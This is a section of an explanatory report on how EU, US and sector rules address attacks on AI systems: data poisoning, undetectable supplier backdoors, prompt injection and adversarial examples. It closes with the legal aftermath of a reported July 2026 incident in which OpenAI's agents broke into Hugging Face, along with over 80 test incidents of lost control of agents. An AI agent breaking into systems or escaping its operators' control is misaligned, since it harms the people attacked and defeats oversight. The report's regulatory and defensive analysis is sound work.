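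NIST's control overlays are more concrete. NIST already has a catalogue of over a thousand security controls, such as rules on who may access a file, and each overlay selects and adapts controls for one kind of AI use. In August 2025, NIST proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The hospital's scoring model would count as predictive. ETSI has mapped its standard to the Cyber AI Profile, which should save work for companies following both.

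The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published ISO/IEC 27001, on managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI. Auditors can certify an organisation against either. A certificate shows that the organisation has a process for finding and treating risks, but not that a particular model resists attack. A more relevant standard, ISO/IEC 27090, gives guidance on security threats to AI systems, but it was still a draft in May 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* cited it.

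### The European draft for high-risk systems

That European document, prEN 18282, is a draft that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems. They aim to give "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. ETSI's baseline largely lacks such criteria.

Under the draft, a provider would first describe the system's circumstances, then identify its vulnerabilities, threats and risks, and then choose measures. The draft sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. Its testing rules include what the attacker is assumed to know and what counts as a pass.

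The draft may be less exact than this suggests. The passage on pass criteria shares a page with four other headings, so it is very unlikely to set a separate figure for every attack and product. Threats to generative AI get about one page, and the other categories get about eleven. A supplier of a generative AI assistant that reads referral letters will therefore probably find less help in the draft than a supplier of a model that scores X-rays.

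Providers may also replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify the substitution in their technical documentation. Some flexibility is unavoidable, because nobody has a complete defence against adversarial examples. But the assessor then has to judge the provider's justification, and this is most likely to happen with the attacks that are hardest to stop.

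The draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. Most of the known attacks used stolen keys or ordinary software flaws, so a provider who followed only prEN 18282 would still be vulnerable to them. Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, could cover some of this gap. The first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

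National standards bodies began collecting comments on the draft standard prEN 18282 in May 2026. Comments closed in Germany on 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and in Denmark on 30 July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). DIN sells the draft from €149.80, while ETSI's standard is free to download.

A positive enquiry result could speed up publication at the expense of quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary fast track that lets AI standards skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry, with the committee addressing comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a weak test that an expert reported in July could be published unchanged. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the fast track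 could undermine consensus. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman asked the European Commission in November 2026 for more openness about how these standards are developed.

CEN-CENELEC list 12 January 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18282. Providers who follow the standard would be presumed to comply with the law only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The first AI standard to reach that stage did so in October 2026 and covers quality management, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). To prepare their cybersecurity now, providers can work from the draft of prEN 18282 or from EN 304 223, which ETSI has mapped to the AI Act.

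## What does European Union law require of high-risk AI systems?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some of this security work. Its main security rules apply to providers of "high-risk AI systems". A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Providers do not have to comply yet, because the EU postponed these rules in July 2026.

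### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can count as high-risk in two ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*. The first concerns products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, that are already covered by other EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess the product before sale. Software that scores chest X-rays, like Changi's, would probably qualify as a medical device.

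The second way a system can count as high-risk is by being used for a purpose listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives credit scoring, sorting job applications and marking exams as examples. A provider can decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must document this decision and register the system, but doesn't need anyone's approval. Systems that profile people, for instance by predicting their economic situation, never qualify for this exception, so credit-scoring systems rarely will.

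Some systems that criminals have good reason to attack are not on the list. Annex III excludes face checks that only confirm people are who they claim to be. A European version of the identity check that Wu and Zhou beat with animated photographs would therefore not be high-risk. The credit-scoring entry also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. An ordinary office assistant such as Copilot is on neither list, even though EchoLeak could make it leak a company's data.

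*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software used solely for convenience, efficiency or automation unrelated to safety does not count as a safety component. However, any component still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. Suppose a lift maker adds AI to shorten waiting times. If an attacker could use the AI to open the doors between floors, it should count as a safety component, but the maker may overlook this if it considers only accidental failures.

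### What Article 15 requires

The main security rule, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. Nolte and colleagues, who analysed the article, conclude that robustness concerns unintended harm and cybersecurity concerns intended harm. For example, a model has a robustness problem if it misreads X-rays because a hospital's new machine produces slightly different images, and a cybersecurity problem if it misreads an X-ray that someone deliberately altered to mislead it.

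The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity to include accidental threats, and a certificate under that law can count as proof that a system meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Nolte and colleagues warn that the difference between the two laws' definitions of cybersecurity may cause confusion.

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults and errors, which providers can achieve partly through backup plans, such as going back to reading scans in order of arrival. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also guard against feedback loops, in which a model's outputs distort the data it later learns from. For example, a loan model that rejects everyone from one district gets no data on which of them would have repaid. Nolte and colleagues add that a model that has stopped learning can also change the data it later receives,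 so its provider may still have to deal with feedback loops to keep it accurate.

Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". The draft standard prEN 18282 covers the same five problems.

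The Act's list of five threats does not include prompt injection, but the list is not exhaustive. A hidden instruction could also count as an input designed to cause the model to "make a mistake", and it is an attempt to alter the system's outputs. A provider who ignored prompt injection because the Act does not name it would take a big legal risk.

The Act doesn't set a figure for an appropriate level of security. Nolte and colleagues explain that a provider has to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and that the residual risk must be acceptable. The state of the art is a weak test on its own, because a provider could match the best published defence and still sell a system that is easy to fool. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison failed on about 38% of attacked images. The rule on residual risk is stricter, because it may require safeguards outside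 the model or rule out the product.

Paragraph 5 is worded slightly more weakly than paragraph 4, because it requires systems to be "resilient" to attacks rather than "as resilient as possible", the standard paragraph 4 sets for faults. Nolte and colleagues suggest that this is because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. Paragraph 5 also mentions only technical solutions, while paragraph 4 requires organisational measures too. The omission is odd because cancelling old access keys and limiting staff permissions would have stopped several of the known attacks. Deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems professionally, do have to take organisational measures to ensure they follow a system's instructions for use.

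The duties in Article 15 apply to whole systems, while most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results. But separate scores can mislead when the parts affect each other. Attacks that hid traffic signs from academic models mostly failed on production cars, partly because the cars kept signs in memory after detecting them. A system can also be less secure than its model. In a hospital, a robust model gives little protection if an intruder can take over the image store and replace the scans.

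### Which flaws are specific to AI

The Act does not define "model flaws", and the term has no established meaning in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a coding mistake, but the attacks that paragraph 5 lists alongside model flaws work even on models with no coding mistakes. Nolte and colleagues propose defining the term as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability.

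They also propose that a vulnerability counts as AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a non-AI one, such as a set of rules written by experts. The MicroDicom bug would remain, because the viewing program would still mishandle a malicious image file. Data poisoning would disappear, because hand-written rules have no training data. Prompt injection would also disappear if the language model that reads the letters were replaced with a simple program that copies the date and the sender's name.

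The test works less well for adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that small changes to many features can add up to a large change in a linear model's score. This is true whether training or a human expert chose the weights, so the weakness could survive replacing the trained weights with an expert's, even though Article 15 names it. In practice, nobody writes a formula with 10,000 weights by hand, and the test gives a sensible answer in most cases. It would help a provider decide which flaws call for the measures listed in paragraph 5 and which fall only under the general duty to resist attacks.

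### Whether "unauthorised third parties" includes a dishonest supplier

The Act doesn't define this phrase either, and how it applies to a supplier depends on who the provider is. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier, and the company plants a backdoor. If the bank puts the classifier into service under its own name, the bank is the provider and the company is a third party.

The company had permission to train the model, so on a narrow reading it was authorised. But it had no permission to make the model approve chosen applicants, and it makes more sense to judge authorisation by permission to alter the outputs than by permission to work on the model. Paragraph 5 supports this broader reading because it covers manipulation of training data and pre-trained components, which suppliers are well placed to carry out. On the broader reading, the bank must protect its system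 against its own supplier.

If the company instead sells the classifier under its own name, it is the provider and cannot be a third party to its own product. It still breaks the rule, because the applicants who buy its secret changes are third parties and the system does not resist them. The term "third party" is hardest to apply if the company uses the key only for itself. Even then, paragraph 1 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, which is hard to reconcile with a deliberate backdoor.

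Proving that a backdoor exists is a bigger obstacle than the law's wording. If the company builds a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, an inspector cannot efficiently find it, even with all the model's weights. The bank would have to rely on measures taken during training, such as supplying the random numbers itself.

The Act gives the bank some help in getting a supplier to cooperate. Under Article 25, providers and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and in 2026 the European Union made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Someone who publishes a free, open-source chest X-ray model therefore has no duty under this article to help the companies that build on it, and those companies remain responsible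 for any backdoor it contains.

### How providers show that they comply

Several other articles turn these broad duties into specific tasks that can be checked. Under Article 9, providers must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and repeat the process throughout the system's life. They must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance. A provider could use the test described earlier, which a system passes if an independent team can push fewer than 1% of critical scans to a lower urgency level. But it could instead choose an easier threshold and a weaker attack, if it can argue that these suit the system's purpose.

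Article 10 requires training data to be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors, and requires providers to document where the data came from. These rules mainly address bias. They would help a provider trace poisoned data to its source, but would not reveal poisoned data that looks ordinary. Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically but does not generally require anyone to keep the exact inputs, so a hospital could comply and still be unable to check later whether someone had altered a scan.

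Before selling a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the legal requirements. Who carries it out depends on the kind of system.

| Kind of system | Example | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, biometrics | Recognising faces in a crowd | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards |
| Annex III, other uses | Credit scoring | The provider itself |
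| Most Annex I products | Chest-scan software | Whoever the product's own law requires, usually an outside body |

Self-assessment is reasonable for an honest provider with competent staff, but it offers almost no protection against a dishonest one. Outside bodies that assess Annex I products can examine the training data, run their own tests and, if nothing else is enough, obtain the trained model with its parameters. This white-box access lets them test a system against much stronger attacks than a buyer usually could.

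Harmonised standards reduce the provider's uncertainty. If the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal and a provider follows that standard, authorities must presume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still challenge the system, but they need grounds to rebut the presumption. Providers may use other methods, but must then justify them without the presumption.

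Some European Union product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer can do this only by also following harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. A weak standard with an easy attack test could therefore let a product skip an independent check as well as gain the presumption of conformity.

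Under Article 99, a provider that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendments extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms. A medical start-up with an annual turnover of €20 million would pay at most €600,000.

### The 2026 delay

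The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. The amending regulation moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union's main reasons were that the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were behind schedule, and that applying the rules on time would have cost companies more than expected.

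The first reason is fairly convincing for cybersecurity. Without an agreed test, a provider that must make its system "resilient" has to guess what an authority will accept, and an outside body has little to measure the system against. But the delay lets providers sell high-risk systems for longer without meeting the security rules, and many of those systems will stay in use for years.

The exemption for older systems makes this problem worse. The Act will apply to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, as long as the provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before those dates. A company that sells its first scan reader in July 2028 could therefore sell the same design to another hospital in 2033 without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public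 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline may cover systems for some public hospitals.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the exemption for Annex III systems ends when a provider has "substantially modified" a system. The regulation refers to "significant changes in their designs", but according to the original Act's preamble, the two ideas are equivalent in substance. Neither phrase makes clear whether retraining a model to resist a new attack would end the exemption. If it would, a provider that fixed a known weakness would have to bring the whole system into compliance, and could avoid the new rules by leaving the weakness alone. The Commission could remove this incentive by stating that security fixes do not end the exemption.

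Machinery is also no longer directly subject to most of the AI Act. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are machinery standards for AI, manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's harmonised standards. Protection should stay about the same if the Commission meets its deadline and copies the security requirements faithfully.

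The Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that it can limit overlapping duties in the AI Act, including those in Article 15. This could spare companies from proving the same thing twice, but a product law that covers only conventional cybersecurity would not give equal protection against adversarial examples or poisoned data.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

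The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. If a high-risk AI system falls under both this law and the AI Act, and meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, authorities must treat it as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust.

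This route could let a provider concentrate on passwords and updates and neglect the model. A passage of the AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 77*, is meant to prevent this. It says the risk assessment should consider AI-specific vulnerabilities, such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks. Preambles are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues note that EU judges give them great weight.

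The Cyber Resilience Act limits the benefit to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers. The European Union kept this limit when it wrote the rule into the AI Act in 2026, because the new paragraph applies only to systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions. A provider that takes this route should therefore make sure the declaration covers its defences against adversarial examples and poisoning.

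One essential requirement is difficult to apply to AI. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, where their risk assessment makes it applicable. CERT/CC's 2020 notice described a known vulnerability in practically every neural network that classifies inputs, so a strict reading of the requirement would ban them all. However, the law counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could use it effectively under practical conditions. A manufacturer could argue that nobody can alter the images its model receives, but that would depend on the security of the whole system around the model.

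The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover medical devices or cars, which have their own security rules. It could help a company that sells loan-scoring software, but not the supplier of the hospital's scan reader.

### Duties for the largest general-purpose models

Many high-risk systems will include a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, made by another company. The AI Act places separate security duties on developers of the most capable of these models, which it calls general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025.

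Developers of AI models with systemic risks must evaluate them, test them with attacks, reduce risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and misuse (Foo, 2025, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*). Article 55 requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for these models, while high-risk systems need an "appropriate" level. Nolte and colleagues considered whether "adequate" sets a lower standard, but found that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use the same word in both places. They also found no robustness requirement for these models, so developers have no explicit duty under Article 55 to prevent accidental failures on unusual inputs.

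Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Under its security chapter, they should state which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including outsiders and their own staff. Article 15 does not explicitly require such a threat model for high-risk systems. The code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

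Developers of smaller general-purpose models have no cybersecurity duties under the Act. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the 13-billion-parameter model in the 250-document experiment needed about

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 calculations,

or about one five-hundredth of the threshold. A hospital supplier that builds on a model of this size would have to find out for itself whether the developer had checked for poisoning.

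### What providers have to report

The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for infrastructure failures and for widespread breaches that affect people in several countries.

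Providers must then investigate. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This is useful after an attack, because retraining or replacing the model could destroy the evidence.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an example close to the chest-scan case: an AI system misreads a medical image, which leads a doctor to make a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. The link between error and harm may be indirect, but the harm must have occurred. A provider that discovers a backdoor before anyone uses it, or stops an attack in time, has nothing to report under this article, so authorities miss warnings that come before anyone gets hurt.

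The definition also excludes some successful attacks. Cutting off a town's electricity for a day would not be an irreversible disruption, although it might harm someone in another way that counts. If a manipulated loan model approved a fraudulent application, the bank would lose money, but this probably would not count as serious harm to property. The draft guidance's example of a reportable breach of fundamental rights is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, but only large-scale interference with those rights would qualify. DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined.

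A provider would not normally report even the misread scan to the AI Act authorities. For medical devices, the Act requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and medical-device law covers other incidents. Providers of Annex III systems have the same narrower duty if another EU law already requires equivalent reports. This avoids duplication, but someone studying attacks on AI would have to combine records from several authorities, whose forms may not include a question about tampering with the model or its inputs.

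The reporting duty covers harmful errors as well as known attacks, so a provider should report a death caused by a wrong score even if it never suspects an attacker. This is better than a duty limited to proven attacks, because investigators could later re-examine the case. But reporting still depends on someone noticing that the AI system contributed to the death.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until the later dates, so hardly any provider can have a clear duty to report yet. Older systems that keep their exemption will not be subject to the reporting duty or to Article 15.

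Developers of the largest general-purpose models have a broader reporting duty under the Code of Practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights. A theft is therefore reportable even if nobody has yet used the weights to cause harm.

The Cyber Resilience Act goes further for the products it covers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in their product, even if no one has been harmed. The requirement also applies to older products.

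## What do other countries and sector regulators require?

The most concrete duties outside the AI Act come from regulators of particular products. A company often needs an authority's permission to sell a medical device or a car, and the authority can refuse if the product is insecure. Legislators wrote most of these rules with ordinary software in mind, so whether a supplier must defend its AI model often depends on how broadly the regulator interprets them.

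### Medical devices in the United States

A supplier needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell its X-ray scoring software in the United States. FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Suppliers obtained most of these authorisations by showing that their device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

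Since March 2023, section 524B of the main US law on food, drugs and devices has set security requirements for medical devices. *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the section's title in the U.S. Code, covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Anyone applying to FDA to market such a device must submit a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after sale, including those that outsiders report, and a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components. The applicant must also have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, and must release updates, as soon as possible if a vulnerability is critical.

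FDA can refuse to start reviewing an application that lacks these documents. According to JD Supra, it generally did not refuse applications on this ground alone until 1 October 2023. An FDA official told RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, that this first step checks only whether an application is complete. Reviewers judge the quality of its contents later and can still turn the device down. Congress also made it illegal to neglect the security processes and updates, so a manufacturer can face court action after its device is on sale.

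"Reasonable assurance" is broad enough to cover an altered X-ray. The bill of materials is less useful against attacks on the model. It would show that the scoring software contains an image library with a known bug, but section 524B requires it to list only software components. It does not have to list training data, and whether a pre-trained model counts as a component is debatable.

The duty to release updates is also hard to meet quickly for models. Retraining a model to resist a new attack also changes how it reads ordinary scans, and FDA generally wants a new submission for changes that could affect performance. Suppliers can avoid the delay of a new submission with a predetermined change control plan, in which FDA approves certain future changes and the supplier's methods for assessing them in advance. A supplier that expects new attacks would do well to include retraining in its plan.

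FDA's most specific advice on attacks against models is a draft from January 2025. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it names data poisoning, model inversion or theft, model evasion (the use of adversarial examples), data leakage, overfitting, bias and performance drift. The last three can occur without an attacker. The draft was still not final on 22 October 2026, according to the security vendor Blue Goat Cyber. The head of FDA's device centre has said that a final version is planned, MedTech Dive reports, but FDA put it on the lower-priority "B-list" of its publication agenda. Even a final version would only be a recommendation, but reviewers can ask about these attacks under section 524B, and a supplier with no answer risks a delay. FDA's finalised guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), covers device security in general.

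Prompt injection has hardly been an issue yet, because by June 2026 FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. Many hospital assistants may never need FDA authorisation. The Congressional Research Service explains that the legal definition of a device excludes software for administrative support, software for keeping patient records, and some software that advises doctors. An assistant that summarises letters and looks up patients could therefore fall outside section 524B, even though an injected instruction could make it leak patients' files.

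### Medical devices in Europe

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, the main EU law on the security of a scan reader is the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. It requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify what security measures the hospital's network needs. Software that informs a diagnosis usually needs a certificate from an outside organization called a notified body. National authorities can take an unsafe device off the market, and each country sets its own fines.

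The regulation does not name any attack on AI models. Because the manufacturer has to manage foreseeable risks, a notified body could still ask how the scoring software handles altered images, but two notified bodies might ask very different questions. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but as under the AI Act, someone first has to notice that the software was involved.

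### Vehicles

Carmakers face a stricter system. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes security a condition of type approval, the permission to sell a model of vehicle. It has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and federal advice on vehicle cybersecurity is voluntary.

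A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system, which is how it organises security from development until the last vehicle of a given type is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, protect against them and test the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the measures on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. It must refuse approval if the risk assessment or the testing is inadequate.

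After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles for attacks and report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its protections still work. Authorities can withdraw the certificate or the approval, which would stop sales. EU vehicle law separately allows fines of up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.

UNECE also makes it harder for a manufacturer to shop around for a lenient authority. Before an authority first grants an approval, it has to send the other authorities its methods and the minimum performance it will accept. They have 14 days to comment, and a working party settles any remaining disagreements. No similar rule requires notified bodies to agree on how strong a test attack on a medical model should be.

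An annex lists the threats every manufacturer must consider. Most concern communications, software updates, stolen keys and malicious messages. The listed threat closest to an adversarial example is tampering with a sensor, such as holding a magnet near the one connected to the gearbox. The annex also lists software "engineered to enable an attack", which would cover a vision model in which a dishonest supplier had planted a backdoor. It does not mention poisoned training data or altered road signs.

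Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could ask about false signs. But the regulation defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and a picture beside the road doesn't touch any of them. The listed remedy for false messages, checking a digital signature, works for radio messages but not for road signs, which have no signature. The annex more usefully suggests comparing data from different sources. A car that checked signs against a map could reject a 5 km/h limit on a motorway, although it might also reject a real temporary limit.

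The rules on evidence are better suited to AI. Vehicles must be able to supply data for analysing attempted and successful attacks. If the data include the camera images, they could help investigators tell an attack that fooled the camera from an ordinary error.

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says that only vehicle manufacturers can apply for approval, not suppliers of parts such as vision models. It also says that manufacturers must identify their suppliers' risks and pass on security requirements. These duties give a manufacturer a strong reason to demand access to a supplier's training records. But like the bank, the manufacturer may be unable to find a well-hidden backdoor in a model it buys.

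### Power, water and banking

For power stations, waterworks and factories, the most specific advice on AI is voluntary. In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published joint guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether they need AI at all, to keep people responsible for safety decisions, and to make sure the plant can run without the model. They also prefer designs in which the control network sends data to the AI system but the AI system has no standing access to the control network. An attacker who manipulated the model could then give operators bad advice but could not use the model to operate equipment directly.

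The binding rules cover cybersecurity in general. In the European Union, the NIS2 Directive applies to most medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, water, health and banking. These organisations must manage security risks, including those from suppliers, and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. National authorities check compliance, and each member state must set its maximum fine for the most important organisations at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States, power companies that run the main grid must follow security standards on matters such as access to control systems. The industry's reliability body audits them, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

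Financial firms in the European Union have had to follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act since January 2025. The bank that hired an outside company to train its loan classifier would have to assess the company, list it in a register and, if the classifier supports an important function, secure the right to inspect and audit the company. The largest institutions must also have testers imitate real attackers on their live systems at least every three years. These testers could try to get a bad loan approved by altering an application, which would reveal far more than a test on held-back applications. But the law does not require them to try this, and a team of network specialists may well spend its time on passwords and servers. Financial supervisors enforce the rules, and each country sets the penalties.

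All these laws are worded broadly enough to cover an attack on AI. An operator that uses a model to detect intruders has to secure it like any other part of its network, but no authority has to check whether someone could train or trick the model into ignoring an attack.

### US government purchasing

The US government can set security conditions for what it buys without regulating the rest of the market. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it fell short of minimum practices. These requirements bind the agencies and affect suppliers only through their contracts.

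Congress was more specific about defence. In the defence authorisation act of December 2025, it required the Defense Department to write a security policy for its own AI within 180 days, and named threats including model tampering, prompt injection and model theft. It also required the department to create a security framework for its AI suppliers and build it into its purchasing rules. Suppliers are bound only once those requirements are in their contracts. A supplier that fails to meet them can lose the work, and one that falsely certifies compliance can owe three times the government's losses.

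Few other laws name attacks on AI as directly as this one. It does not directly protect the hospital or the bank, though both would benefit if defence suppliers sold the same hardened models to everyone.

### California and New York on model weights

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of the largest AI models. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenues above $500 million.

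These developers must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff (Mayer Brown, 2025). This addresses both theft and backdoors planted by insiders. Developers must update the framework at least once a year (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). California's attorney general enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation.

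The law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer with weak security complies if it describes that security honestly, and it can lower its own standard later if it publishes the change with reasons. Stanford Law School (2025), reviewing the bill a month before it became law, found no specific requirement to test robustness. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The EU's Code of Practice calls for a report within five days even if nobody has been hurt. A warning that comes only after stolen weights have hurt someone is of little use to the hospitals and companies that could have prepared for white-box attacks.

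A published framework is enforceable because a developer that breaks its own published rules also breaks the law. In February 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had done this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the allegation, and the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. That version required "reasonable" cybersecurity protections and barred developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The advocacy group preferred it to California's law because the state would have recourse against a company that failed to protect the public, even if the company had been open about its practices. The governor signed the act in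 December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

Neither state's law covers the supplier of the X-ray model, which is far too small. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

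### Consumer-protection law after July 2026

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, US officials turned to much older laws. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, saying it might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws, Dempsey reports. Alabama demanded documents on 20 August, and California did so on 30 September. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena demands information and does not mean that the FTC has found a violation.

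California sued OpenAI on 16 November, making two claims, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges, for example, that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. The second claim is that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights a whole community shares.

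California says OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on either claim.

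The state wants up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. But courts can count each misleading statement to the public separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson on that basis. The court orders that California wants may matter more than the money, since they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models, and the state also asks for any profits from the alleged violations.

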